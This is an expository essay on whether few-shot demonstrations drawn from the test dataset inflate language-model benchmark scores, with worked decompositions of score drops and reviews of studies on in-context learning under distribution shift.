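# Do demonstrations from the test distribution inflate few-shot scores of language models?

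## How few-shot tests work and what an inflated score would be

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that predicts how a given text continues. Many tasks can be written as text to continue, so researchers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and count how often the model is right. In a few-shot test, the model sees some solved examples before each question. These examples usually come from the same dataset as the questions, which may make models score higher than they would on questions unlike the examples.

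Suppose the task is to sort product reviews by sentiment. A prompt, the text that the tester feeds to the model, might look like this:

> The zip broke after two days. → negative
>
> Fits well and looks even better. → positive
>
> Stopped charging within a week. →

A capable model continues with "negative". The first two lines are demonstrations, solved examples with both input and answer, and the last line is the test item. Nobody trains the model on these lines, so its weights (the numbers that training sets) don't change. It infers the task from the prompt alone, which is why researchers call this in-context learning.

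Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the method famous with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They tested it zero-shot, with an instruction but no demonstrations; one-shot, with a single demonstration; and few-shot, with as many demonstrations as the prompt would hold, typically 10 to 100. The survey by Schoch and Ji (2025), *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, uses the same three settings. The main difference now is that prompts can hold more demonstrations. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes few-shot prompts with 100, 200 or 300.

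### Where the demonstrations come from

Most datasets are divided into splits. Developers fit a model on the training split, tune their choices on the development split and report a score on the test split. A few-shot test does not fit the model, so the training split can supply solved examples for the prompt.

For each test item, Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the task's training split. Two of their datasets, LAMBADA (guess the last word of a passage) and StoryCloze (pick the right ending for a story), had no labelled training split, so they used the development split instead. Winograd, a collection of pronoun puzzles, existed only as a single set, so they drew demonstrations from the same set they tested on. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) also drew demonstrations, 16 by default, from the training data of each dataset they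 tested on.

Work from 2026 still follows this custom. The cross-domain evaluation of that year, despite its name, draws its examples from the same dataset as the question. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, takes demonstrations from the same task and setting as the question unless it states otherwise, and excludes the question's own image from the pool. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* that most studies of in-context learning assume good demonstrations from the same domain are available.

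This practice is sensible because the examples already have labels and are in the right format, and two laboratories that follow the same recipe get comparable numbers. It also continues an older custom. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers split a dataset at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. They then found that models with very high scores on such splits often failed on text from another source, sometimes because they had relied on crude rules of thumb that happened to work in that dataset.

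Brown and colleagues listed a smaller risk of learning an overly narrow distribution as one advantage of few-shot testing, since the model sees a few dozen examples instead of thousands. That is plausible, but the remaining risk could still matter, and whether it does has to be tested.

Here, a distribution is the source and process that examples come from, such as one dataset with its own texts, topics, labels and style. Demonstrations are matched when they come from the same distribution as the test items, and mismatched when they show the same task but come from a different distribution. The difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

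### Kinds of shift

A dataset can be described by a joint probability p(x, y), where x is the input and y is the answer. This equals p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input appears and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is for that input. Either factor can differ between the demonstrations and the test items.

The input text may change while the rule for answering stays the same (covariate shift). Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, give the example of sentiment in tweets and in movie reviews. Tweets tend to convey sentiment through emotion, so demonstrations from one source are a poor guide to how text from the other will read.

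Label frequencies may differ between datasets. Most product reviews in a dataset might be positive, while most tweets addressed to an airline are complaints. A model that has read nine positive demonstrations out of ten may lean towards "positive", which raises its score on the reviews and lowers it on the tweets. The 2026 study of vision-language models balances the labels among its demonstrations where possible, so that a gain cannot come from label frequencies alone.

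The rule that links input to answer may also change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. They call this change "label shift", whereas *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) call it "concept shift" and reserve "label shift" for changes in how often each answer occurs.

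Finally, the answer format may differ. Formally this is one more change in p(y | x), but it deserves separate treatment because it can be so superficial. In LAMBADA the right answer is always a single final word. A model has no way of knowing that, and wastes probability on longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% on it zero-shot and 86.4% when several demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank layout made the convention plain. With just one demonstration it fell to 72.5%. (The zero-shot prompt had a different layout, so the ten-point gain is not purely the work of the demonstrations.)

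According to the TableShift study, changes in inputs, label frequencies and the rule linking inputs to labels occur in an unknown mixture in almost all real settings. Demonstrations also convey several things at once. Min and colleagues list four: the pairing of inputs with correct labels, the kind of input text, the set of possible labels, and the format. If adding matched demonstrations raises a score, the increase alone does not show which of these the model used.

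It may also have used a shortcut, a pattern that is not part of the task and predicts the answer in one dataset only. Li and colleagues describe a well-known example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The people who wrote the sentences often produced contradictions by negating the original, so words such as "no" and "never" predicted the label "contradiction". Models can also pick up shortcuts from a prompt. Schoch and Ji collect experiments in which the cue was the text's length, its writing style, stray symbols or even a topic such as food. Matched demonstrations can show a model the dataset's shortcuts along with its format. The TruthfulQA team raised this concern about its own benchmark, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

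### Splitting a fall in score into two parts

Suppose a model scores well on one dataset with matched demonstrations, and much worse on a second dataset with the same demonstrations. The demonstrations may not account for the whole drop, because the second dataset may be harder. In that case, the model would have done worse there with any prompt.

A little notation separates the two. Let A(D, T) be the model's accuracy on test items from distribution T when the demonstrations come from D, and let A0(T) be its zero-shot accuracy on T. Call the original dataset P and the other one Q. Then:

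- matched gain on P = A(P, P) − A0(P)
- transferred gain on Q = A(P, Q) − A0(Q)

Each few-shot score is thus a zero-shot score plus a gain. Subtracting the score on Q from the score on P gives:

**A(P, P) − A(P, Q) = [A0(P) − A0(Q)] + [matched gain on P − transferred gain on Q]**

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, as measured by zero-shot accuracy. The second is the lost benefit, or how much less the demonstrations help when the test items no longer resemble them. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any model. The only thing open to dispute is whether the first bracket measures difficulty.

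Take an invented case, with product reviews as P and tweets as Q:

| Test items | Zero-shot | With product-review demonstrations | With tweet demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 80 | 90 | not tested |
| Tweets | 65 | 67 | 74 |

With product-review demonstrations, accuracy falls 23 points, from 90 on the reviews to 67 on the tweets. The tweets are harder even without demonstrations (65 against 80), which accounts for 15 of those points. The other 8 come from the demonstrations helping less on the tweets, where they add 2 points instead of 10.

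The last column shows that tweet demonstrations would raise the tweet score from 67 to 74, so 7 of the 8 lost points come from having the wrong demonstrations. The other point is lost because even matched demonstrations add slightly less on tweets (9 points) than on reviews (10).

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar calculation, but measures difficulty by the matched score on each dataset instead of the zero-shot score used in the equation above. Its "source drop", A(P, P) − A(P, Q), equals an in-domain difference, A(P, P) − A(Q, Q), plus a "target drop", A(Q, Q) − A(P, Q). For the invented case, this gives 16 + 7 instead of 15 + 8.

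Their thought experiment shows why the split matters. A model given examples from its home domain scores 90 there and 75 on each of two other domains, an apparent loss of 15 points in both. With examples from the new domain, it would have scored 80 on one and 70 on the other. Using examples from the home domain therefore lowered its score by 5 points in the first case and raised it by 5 in the second.

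In tests of real models, dataset difficulty explained most of the results. GPT-4, tested on sentiment with four demonstrations, averaged 95.2 with demonstrations from the test domain and 94.7 with demonstrations from another. Its worst source drop was 11 points, while its worst target drop was only 2. The models were from 2023 and the shifts were mild, mostly changes of topic, but in general a large drop between two datasets is weak evidence about demonstrations until someone has checked how hard the second dataset is.

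Zero-shot scores and scores with matched demonstrations can give very different estimates of how much harder one test is than another. GPT-3 scored 64.3 zero-shot on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 14.4 on WebQuestions, another question-answering set, a gap of about 50 points. With matched demonstrations the scores were 71.2 and 41.5, and the gap shrank to about 30. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data, and that the demonstrations let it adapt. If so, its zero-shot score on WebQuestions was low partly because the prompt did not make clear what kind of answer was expected. Neither measure of difficulty is the true one, so it is safest to report all the scores.

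Few studies do, but Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, supply every number the equation needs. Their original items are short movie-review sentences. Their edited items are the same kind of sentence with the sentiment reversed, for instance by opening with "I can't say", and with the label corrected to fit. The prompts contained 32 demonstrations. The last two columns below apply the equation to their accuracies:

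| Model | Original items: zero-shot / original demonstrations | Edited items: zero-shot / original demonstrations / edited demonstrations | Difficulty | Lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 / 98.9 | 93.6 / 62.6 / 85.6 | 4.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 100 | 84.5 / 46.1 / 93.9 | 15.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 / 100 | 91.8 / 96.7 / 99.8 | 8.2 | −4.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 / 100 | 97.3 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 2.7 | −2.6 |

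The lost benefit is very large for the two smaller models and negative for the two larger ones, because the original demonstrations helped the larger models on the edited items. I would not treat the sizes of these effects as typical. The edits are deliberately awkward, and the models had to answer in a single token (a word or piece of a word) without reasoning first. The test set also seems to contain about 110 sentences, since the zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110.

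The phrase "lost benefit" does not fit Qwen3.5-9B's result in the table. The model scores 100 on the original items with or without demonstrations, so the demonstrations added nothing to its score there. All 38.4 points come from the original demonstrations lowering its score on the edited items from 84.5 to 46.1. The perfect score doesn't show that the demonstrations were useless on the original items, since a model already at 100 has no room to improve. In the invented case, by contrast, the demonstrations raise the score on reviews, and most of that gain does not transfer. Both patterns make the second bracket positive, but only the gain on P raises the published score.

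The transferred gain is not always small, either. Liu and colleagues gave models demonstrations from one reasoning benchmark and questions from another, which is a bigger change than switching datasets within one task. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, gained 12.3 points over zero-shot on a set of ordering puzzles when given examples of formal proofs. The 4-billion-parameter version lost 19.7 points on the same puzzles with one choice of demonstrations from another benchmark. An evaluator cannot estimate the transferred gain, even roughly, from the matched gain alone.

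### Inflated for which claim?

A score is inflated when it is higher than the quantity someone uses it to estimate. A score of 90% can therefore be accurate for one claim in a paper and inflated for another.

Read narrowly, the score of 90 in the invented case measures how well the model sorts these product reviews when its prompt contains other reviews from the same dataset. A shop that wants to sort more reviews of the same kind, and has some labelled ones to put in the prompt, should expect a score of about 90. Taking the demonstrations from the same dataset doesn't bias this estimate, though contamination (test items in the model's training data) could.

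People rarely stop at the narrow reading. They take the 90 as a measure of how well the model judges sentiment in any text, including tweets and emails. How far the score on tweets falls below 90 depends on what they can put in the prompt. The model scores 65 with no demonstrations, 67 with the product reviews, and 74 with a few labelled tweets. The matched demonstrations explain only part of these shortfalls. An evaluator who had reported the zero-shot score of 80 would also have overstated the zero-shot result on tweets, by 15 points. With product-review demonstrations, the score falls by 23 points, and 8 of those are due to the demonstrations, whose benefit shrinks from 10 points to 2.

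The same problem affects comparisons between models. In Qiu and colleagues' data, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both score 100 with matched demonstrations on the original items, so a leaderboard built on those scores would rank them as equals. With the same demonstrations on the edited items, one scores 46.1 and the other 96.7.

A score can also estimate the most a model can do when prompted well. For this purpose, a zero-shot score is often a worse guide than a few-shot one. Brown and colleagues write that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what format the questioner wants. Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which leaves unclear what the table should contain. GPT-3 scored 14.4 on WebQuestions zero-shot and 41.5 with a few dozen demonstrations, so 14.4 is hard to read as the limit of what it knew. Matched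 demonstrations are legitimate for this purpose, and the resulting score may even be too low, since a better instruction or a better choice of examples might raise it.

The exception is when the demonstrations reveal a shortcut, such as that long reviews in this dataset tend to be negative. Some of the 90 then reflects a quirk of the dataset rather than skill at judging sentiment. The matched score alone doesn't show whether the model used the quirk or understood what the tester wanted. Demonstrations from a second dataset with the same answer format can help tell the two apart, because they should still convey the format but not the first dataset's quirk.

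## Theory and artificial tasks

Whether demonstrations from one dataset help with questions from another depends on how a model uses them. It may use them to identify which of the tasks it has already learned is required, or it may work out a rule from them. Artificial tasks, such as predicting the values of a mathematical function, are useful for studying this because the experimenter knows the true rule and controls how much the question differs from the demonstrations.

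### Identifying a known task

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave the idea of task identification a mathematical form. They treat a model's training text as a mixture of many tasks. Each passage belongs to one of them but carries no label to show which, so the model must infer the task in order to predict the text. A prompt poses the same problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task after reading the demonstrations is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability that it would produce those demonstrations:

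**P(task | demonstrations) ∝ P(task) · P(demonstrations | task)**

A hypothetical model can perform only two tasks, labelling sentiment and labelling topic, and initially treats topic as nine times as likely as sentiment. If each demonstration is four times as probable under sentiment as under topic, five demonstrations multiply the odds of sentiment by 4⁵, or 1,024. The odds move from 9 to 1 against sentiment to about 114 to 1 in favour. The model now assigns a probability of about 99% to sentiment, but the demonstrations have not made it any better at labelling sentiment.

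Wies and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a model given enough demonstrations gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error rate. The number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially with the precision required. Every task must make up some minimum share of the training text, the tasks must be distinguishable, and passages on either side of a separator must be nearly independent. Xie and colleagues (2022) had earlier given a similar Bayesian account, but only for one family of artificial texts and in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations.

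The proof assumes that the demonstrations and the test item come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for mismatched demonstrations. The account still implies that if judging product reviews and judging tweets are one task to the language model, it can identify that task equally well from either, and reviews should raise its score on tweets about as much as tweets would. If it has learned them as two tasks, perhaps with different labels or conventions, reviews would lead it to the wrong one. Separate tasks are a real possibility in the framework of Wies and colleagues, where a task is a distribution over whole strings, and the kind of input text is part of it.

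The inputs in the demonstrations can therefore steer the inference as well as the answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, analyse an idealised model whose training tasks are noisy linear functions, each with its own typical inputs. Building on a result by Lin and Lee (2024), they express the odds between any two tasks, a and b, in this form:

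**new odds = old odds × exp(input term + answer term)**

The input term is positive when the inputs in the prompt are closer to those typical of task a than of task b. Under mild assumptions, the answer term is positive when a's function fits the demonstrated answers better than b's. The input term sums one contribution from each demonstration and one from the query (the test item at the end of the prompt). With 16 demonstrations, the query supplies 1 of 17 contributions, so if the demonstrations look like one task and the query looks like another, the demonstrations will usually outweigh the query. In a numerical check with four tasks whose functions fitted about equally well, the task with the most similar inputs received the most weight.

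### Learning a rule

If a model instead learns a rule from the demonstrations, the effect of a mismatch depends on the kind of rule. For example, if the correct answers lie on a straight line, a program that fits a line through two exact demonstrations would be accurate on questions at any distance from them, while a program that averages the nearest demonstrations would become less accurate as the questions moved further away.

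Both accounts are therefore compatible with either inflated or accurate scores. Their predictions differ more clearly on two other points. Identifying a task should take only a few demonstrations, and more should add little, whereas learning a function with 20 unknown weights takes about 20 demonstrations. A model that can only identify tasks should also fail on a rule it never saw in training, even if every demonstration matches the query.

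### Two shifts under one name

Papers on this subject use "out of distribution" for two situations, which I will call a training shift and a query shift. In a training shift, the whole prompt is unlike the model's training data, although its demonstrations and query may match each other perfectly. In a query shift, the query is unlike the demonstrations.

The benefit of matched demonstrations can fail to carry over to new test items only if there is a query shift. A benchmark that takes its demonstrations and questions from one dataset has no query shift, even if the questions are unfamiliar to the model. Many of the best-known failures of in-context learning on artificial tasks come from training shifts, but people sometimes mistakenly cite them as evidence that models depend on matched demonstrations.

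### Small transformers trained on functions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested both shifts. They trained a small transformer (9.5 million parameters), the type of network behind today's language models, only on number problems. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and the answer was their weighted sum. The 20 weights changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to work them out from the demonstrations. Twenty exact demonstrations are enough in principle, because least squares, a standard statistical method, then recovers the weights perfectly.

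To create a query shift, they fixed the sign of each number across all the demonstrations in a prompt. For example, the first number might always be positive and the second always negative. The query almost always had a different combination of signs, so it fell in a different region from the demonstrations. In another test, the query repeated one demonstration exactly. The errors below are scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

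| Query | Error with 20 demonstrations | Error with 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the demonstrations | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| In a different region from the demonstrations | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Identical to one of the demonstrations | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Moving the query to another region tripled the error with 20 demonstrations and made it almost seven times as large with 40. Garg and colleagues still describe the model as unaffected by the mismatch. That is reasonable in absolute terms, since an error of 0.004 is tiny, and a method that averaged the nearest examples did far worse. Some of the increase may also have come from the model never having trained on prompts whose demonstrations all shared the same signs. Larger models in this study generally did better under the mismatch.

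A prompt can contain the answer when the query repeats one of its demonstrations. With only 10 demonstrations, the error on a repeated query was 0.001. On a fresh query, even the best possible method would have an expected error of 0.5, because 10 examples provide only half the information needed to determine 20 weights.

Garg and colleagues also placed the query at right angles to every demonstration, so that the demonstrations contained no information about the answer. The error rose to nearly 1, but no method could have done better. Text demonstrations can also lack the information needed to answer. Sincere product reviews, for example, cannot show how a tester wants sarcasm labelled, so a fall in score on sarcastic tweets might reflect only that missing information.

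Shifting the inputs away from the training distribution raised the error much more. When Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs in both the demonstrations and the query, the error with 40 demonstrations rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Larger inputs produce larger answers, which could account for some of the increase, but shrinking the inputs to a third of their size also raised the error, to 0.30.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, likewise shifted the demonstrations and the query together. During training, each of the ten numbers in an input varied around 0. At test time, they varied around 2 in a mild shift and around 4 in a severe one. The severe shift puts a typical input about four times as far from zero as in training. Transformers got gradually worse under the mild shift and stopped learning from the demonstrations under the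 severe one. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also compared transformers with a simpler kind of network and found that a model's rank without a shift did not predict its rank with one.

Wang and colleagues trained separate models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each model on all three. Each model had close to zero error on the type it had trained on, and on other types it did about as well as the best-fitting function of that type. For example, when a model trained on linear functions was shown points from a curve, it in effect fitted a linear function to them. These results are consistent with a combination of the two accounts, in which a model identifies a familiar family of functions and then uses the demonstrations to choose one of them.

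They found a similar limit in Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024. The inputs were vectors taken from the model's internal representations of words, and a random rule assigned them to ten classes. Even with hundreds of matched demonstrations, accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. The model did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the query and repeat its label. A small transformer trained on the classification task could do it, so the task is possible for this kind of network. The result is evidence against the idea that language models can learn any rule from examples, but the experiment involved no query shift.

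Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that how far a model generalizes beyond its training tasks depends on how varied those tasks were. They trained models on linear functions of ten numbers whose weights pointed within a given angle of a central direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well mainly on functions from the training region. Above it, they did well on functions in every direction, including the one opposite the center. A perfect Bayesian learner could not do this, because it would assign no probability to functions outside its training region.

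This is good evidence that transformers can do more than choose among known tasks, but they needed very broad training. In ten dimensions, a region reaching 120 degrees from its centre contains about 94% of all directions. With few demonstrations, the models trained on narrower regions beat least squares on functions from their own region, because they could rule out most alternatives in advance. Like Wang and colleagues, Goddard and colleagues kept the demonstrations and the query matched.

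### When the query leaves the range of the demonstrations

The most negative results come from Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. Most of their experiments again concern training shifts. They trained transformers on polynomials whose coefficients lay between −1 and 1, then widened that range at test time. For straight lines, the error relative to the size of the answers rose from 0.00002 with no shift to 0.02 when the range doubled, 0.15 when it tripled and 0.65 when it was ten times as wide. Least squares, given the same demonstrations, had no error at any width.

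In one experiment, Naim and colleagues held 40 demonstrations fixed and moved only the query. The inputs were lists of ten numbers, and the function was a small random neural network. As the query moved beyond the range of the demonstrations, the model's predictions levelled off at fixed values. The true functions keep growing in proportion to the distance, so the gap between them and the predictions widens. Naim and colleagues plot these predictions but don't report an error for them. They do report errors for the same kind of function when the demonstrations and query spread out together. On a scale where always predicting zero would score 1, the error was 0.229 with no shift and 0.768 when the inputs covered three times the training range.

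They traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights each earlier part of the prompt. In a model trained on straight lines, they kept the demonstrations within the training range and drew queries from a range nine times as wide. Attention in the first layer then became so concentrated that the model was in effect using fewer than two positions in the prompt. But forcing the model to spread its attention more evenly did not fix the predictions, even when they trained new models that way from the start.

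Garg and colleagues' model, by contrast, tolerated a query in a different region from the demonstrations, probably because the query was typical of the model's training data and only the demonstrations were unusual. Naim and colleagues' query was outside the range of both the demonstrations and the training data. Wider training also helped in Naim and colleagues' tests. With coefficients drawn from a range five times the original, the error was 4.29 for a model trained on the original range and 0.03 for one trained on the wider range.

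These studies suggest that a query shift does little harm when the query is familiar from training and the demonstrations contain enough information to determine the rule. Tweets and product reviews are both familiar to a modern language model, but it is much less certain that text demonstrations contain enough information to determine the rule.

### Language models on formal tasks

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested a query shift in steps on language models rather than on small transformers trained for the purpose. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 or 2024. Each made 1.89 million predictions on nine tasks that used as little natural language as possible, to prevent the models from using prior knowledge of a subject.

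For each task, a program generated strings of symbols according to fixed probabilities. Demonstrations always came from one version of the program. Test items came from five versions, at distances of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 from the one used for demonstrations. The distance is the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities. Prompts contained up to 100 demonstrations. De Wynter also flipped 5% of the labels to detect memorised answers, so a model that had learned a task could score at most 95%.

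The table gives the best accuracy for each task, averaged over models, and the average length of the inputs in the nearest and farthest test sets.

| Task | What the model must do | Best average accuracy (%) | Input length in characters, nearest → farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80 | 18 → 17 |
| Pattern matching | Decide whether a string contains "abcabb" | 94 | 40 → 179 |
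| Reversal | Decide whether one half is the other half reversed | 61 | 86 → 567 |
| Stack | Check the result of adding and removing symbols | 73 | 97 → 263 |
| Hamiltonian path | Decide whether a path visits every point of a graph once | 89 | 695 → 851 |
| Maze, complete | Decide whether some moves join two parts of a path | 77 | 174 → 178 |
| Maze, solve | Decide whether some moves lead to the exit | 63 | 429 → 498 |
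| Vending machine, verify | Check a final balance | 81 | 105 → 128 |
| Vending machine, sum | Calculate a final balance | 16 | not given |

Average accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and peaked at 50 to 100. That is more demonstrations than identification alone would seem to require, although part of the improvement came from the models learning to answer in the requested format. The proportion of each label among the demonstrations mattered little. GPT-4o did as well when every demonstration had the same label as when the labels were mixed.

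Accuracy fell as the test items differed more from the demonstrations. De Wynter fitted a straight line to the accuracies and found an average slope of −0.6. The slope was −0.4 for prompts with demonstrations alone and −0.5 for prompts that added a description of the task. It was steepest, at −1.4, for chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is "brittle" to such shifts, especially with chain-of-thought.

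De Wynter does not state the unit of the slopes, but judging from the other figures, it is probably percentage points per step from one test set to the next. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought had a slope of −2.7, and its accuracy across the five test sets had a standard deviation of 4 points. A loss of 2.7 points per step would produce a spread of about that size, while a loss of 2.7 points per unit of distance would produce a spread of less than 1 point.

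On that reading, scores fell by 2.4 points on average, and by 5.6 points with chain-of-thought, over the four steps from the nearest test set to the farthest. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought lost about 11 points. By the same arithmetic, going from the fewest demonstrations to the most added between 26 and 31 points on average. The fall was therefore small compared with the improvement from adding demonstrations, even at the greatest distance tested.

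We also can't attribute the whole fall to the demonstrations, because the farther test sets mostly contained longer inputs, which are harder under any prompt. Reversal had the steepest average slope of any task, −1.7, and its inputs grew to more than six times their original length. The slopes therefore combine two parts of the earlier decomposition, difficulty and lost benefit. The conventional machine-learning models that de Wynter ran for comparison also got worse on the farther test sets, except on parity, where input length hardly changed.

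Answers in the wrong format also complicate the results. De Wynter counted them all as errors, and reports that the sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts became "hard to spot" when they were left out. In a control with random labels, GPT-4o had no rule to learn from the demonstrations, yet its chain-of-thought accuracy still fell by 1.3 points per step. With real labels, it fell by 3.1 points per step on the same eight tasks, so more than a third of that fall may have had nothing to do with learning from the demonstrations.

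"Brittle" is a strong word for an average loss of 2.4 points, but de Wynter's choice makes more sense given the paper's definition of learning, which requires a model to keep its error low on any distribution of test items. By that standard, any steady decline counts against the model. The size of the decline matters more to someone reading a benchmark score, and only GPT-4o with chain-of-thought declined enough to change many conclusions.

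De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering even when not asked to, because the tester cannot control those steps. De Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks but to remain sensitive to shifts. The omission is important because chain-of-thought prompts produced the strongest effect in the study. Reasoning models might share the weakness, or they might avoid it because they have had far more training in reasoning than GPT-4o.

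### From artificial tasks to language

Artificial tasks deliberately remove much of the knowledge that a language model would bring to real text, so de Wynter warns against applying the results directly to natural language. Some prior training matters even for strings of arbitrary symbols. A randomly initialised Qwen 2 model scored zero on every task de Wynter gave it, while the trained version scored 73.5% on pattern matching with 20 demonstrations. With real text, a model knows much more about the task in advance, so identifying the task can probably account for more of its score.

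Wang and colleagues have some direct evidence of this. They gave a language model sentences that it could classify by sentiment, by type or by location, and replaced the labels with meaningless strings such as "RqF". Without being told which of the three to use, the model increasingly used the right one as the number of demonstrations grew. For sentiment, it only needed to learn that the labels stood for sentiment, not what positive sentiment is. It could presumably have learned that just as well from a few tweets as from a few reviews, but Wang and colleagues did not test mismatched demonstrations here.

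The function experiments also leave out shortcuts. Only one linear function fits 40 exact examples of a linear function with 20 weights, so any linear rule a model finds that fits them is the right one. With 40 product reviews, many rules fit, and some of them are shortcuts. Experiments in which only one rule fits can measure how far a model extends that rule, but they cannot show which rule it would use when several fit.

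Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, come closer to that situation, and their tests include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. Their questions describe invented creatures in a tree of categories. Some facts are missing, and the model must propose hypotheses that explain a set of observations. Several sets of hypotheses usually work, and the best is the simplest. For example, if all rats and all squirrels are mammals, supposing that all rodents are mammals is better than making a separate assumption about each. The models often explained all the observations but missed the simplest hypotheses. Demonstrations and other aids to reasoning improved the results only moderately.

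A model that learns one rule about rats and another about squirrels has no rule to apply to a question about beavers. If models treat demonstrations in the same way, they could learn a rule that applies to only one dataset. This failure would be hard to recognise from Sun and Saparov's scores alone, because accuracy was above 80% on the simplest trees and fell as the trees grew taller even in prompts with no demonstrations.

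De Wynter could place the test sets at exact distances from the demonstrations because a program had generated both. Nobody knows the probabilities behind a collection of product reviews or tweets, so nobody can tell whether moving from one to the other resembles a distance of 0.2 or 0.85. Only experiments on the datasets themselves can show how much changing datasets lowers scores.

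## Experiments that replace the demonstrations

An experimenter can check whether demonstrations from one dataset work on another by changing either the test or the demonstrations and keeping the other fixed. If only the demonstrations change, the test's difficulty can't explain a difference in scores, because the questions stay the same.

Let Q be the dataset under test and P another dataset for the same task. Subtracting the transferred gain on Q from the matched gain on Q cancels the zero-shot score:

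**[A(Q, Q) − A0(Q)] − [A(P, Q) − A0(Q)] = A(Q, Q) − A(P, Q)**

Calderon and colleagues call the right-hand side the target drop. In the invented example of product reviews and tweets, it is 7 points. If it is close to zero, matched demonstrations helped the model no more than demonstrations from the other dataset would have.

A remaining weakness of these experiments is that swapping datasets changes many things at once, including how carefully people labelled the examples. A mismatched prompt can even score higher than a matched one because its demonstrations are better.

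### Random labels and random sentences

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Min and colleagues varied the parts of the demonstrations separately. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets in which the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. They used each model with two methods. The direct method gives the model a text and scores each possible label. The channel method gives it a label and scores how likely the text is to follow.

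*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* first kept the 16 texts in each prompt but replaced their labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain over zero-shot on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification. Evidently the models could already pair most texts with the right answers, and the demonstrations helped in some way other than teaching those pairings.

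Min and colleagues next replaced the demonstration texts with random sentences from an unrelated corpus, each paired with a random label from the correct set. They tested GPT-J and MetaICL, a smaller model with extra training on few-shot prompts, on nine datasets. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method. On multiple choice, GPT-J with the direct method did worse than with no demonstrations. MetaICL's scores with the direct method hardly changed, which Min and colleagues attribute to its extra training.

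Two further changes tested what else the demonstrations contributed. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points and the channel method's by at most 2. Prompts with only texts or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse.

The loss of 3 to 16 points with random sentences probably overstates the loss from using well-labelled demonstrations from a different dataset for the same task. Suppose the test items are product reviews. A random news sentence might give the demonstration "The council approved the bridge on Tuesday → negative", which does not show the task. A labelled tweet such as "Two hours on the tarmac, thanks a lot → negative" comes from a different source but still shows someone judging sentiment. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, only the tweet is evidence for the right task.

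However, they do not set an upper limit, because correctly labelled demonstrations can also mislead a model. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the original movie reviews misled Qwen3.5-9B.

Min and colleagues concluded that attaching random labels to unlabelled texts from the right dataset could bring zero-shot scores close to the full few-shot score. Much of the gain from matched demonstrations in their experiments therefore came from the label set, the layout and the kind of text, rather than from the answers in the demonstrations. Of these three, only the kind of text is necessarily tied to the dataset.

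### Larger models pay more attention to labels

The finding about random labels did not hold everywhere, even in the original experiment. With GPT-J on a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a mild test, because when there are two possible labels, about half the random ones are right and the wrong ones follow no alternative rule.

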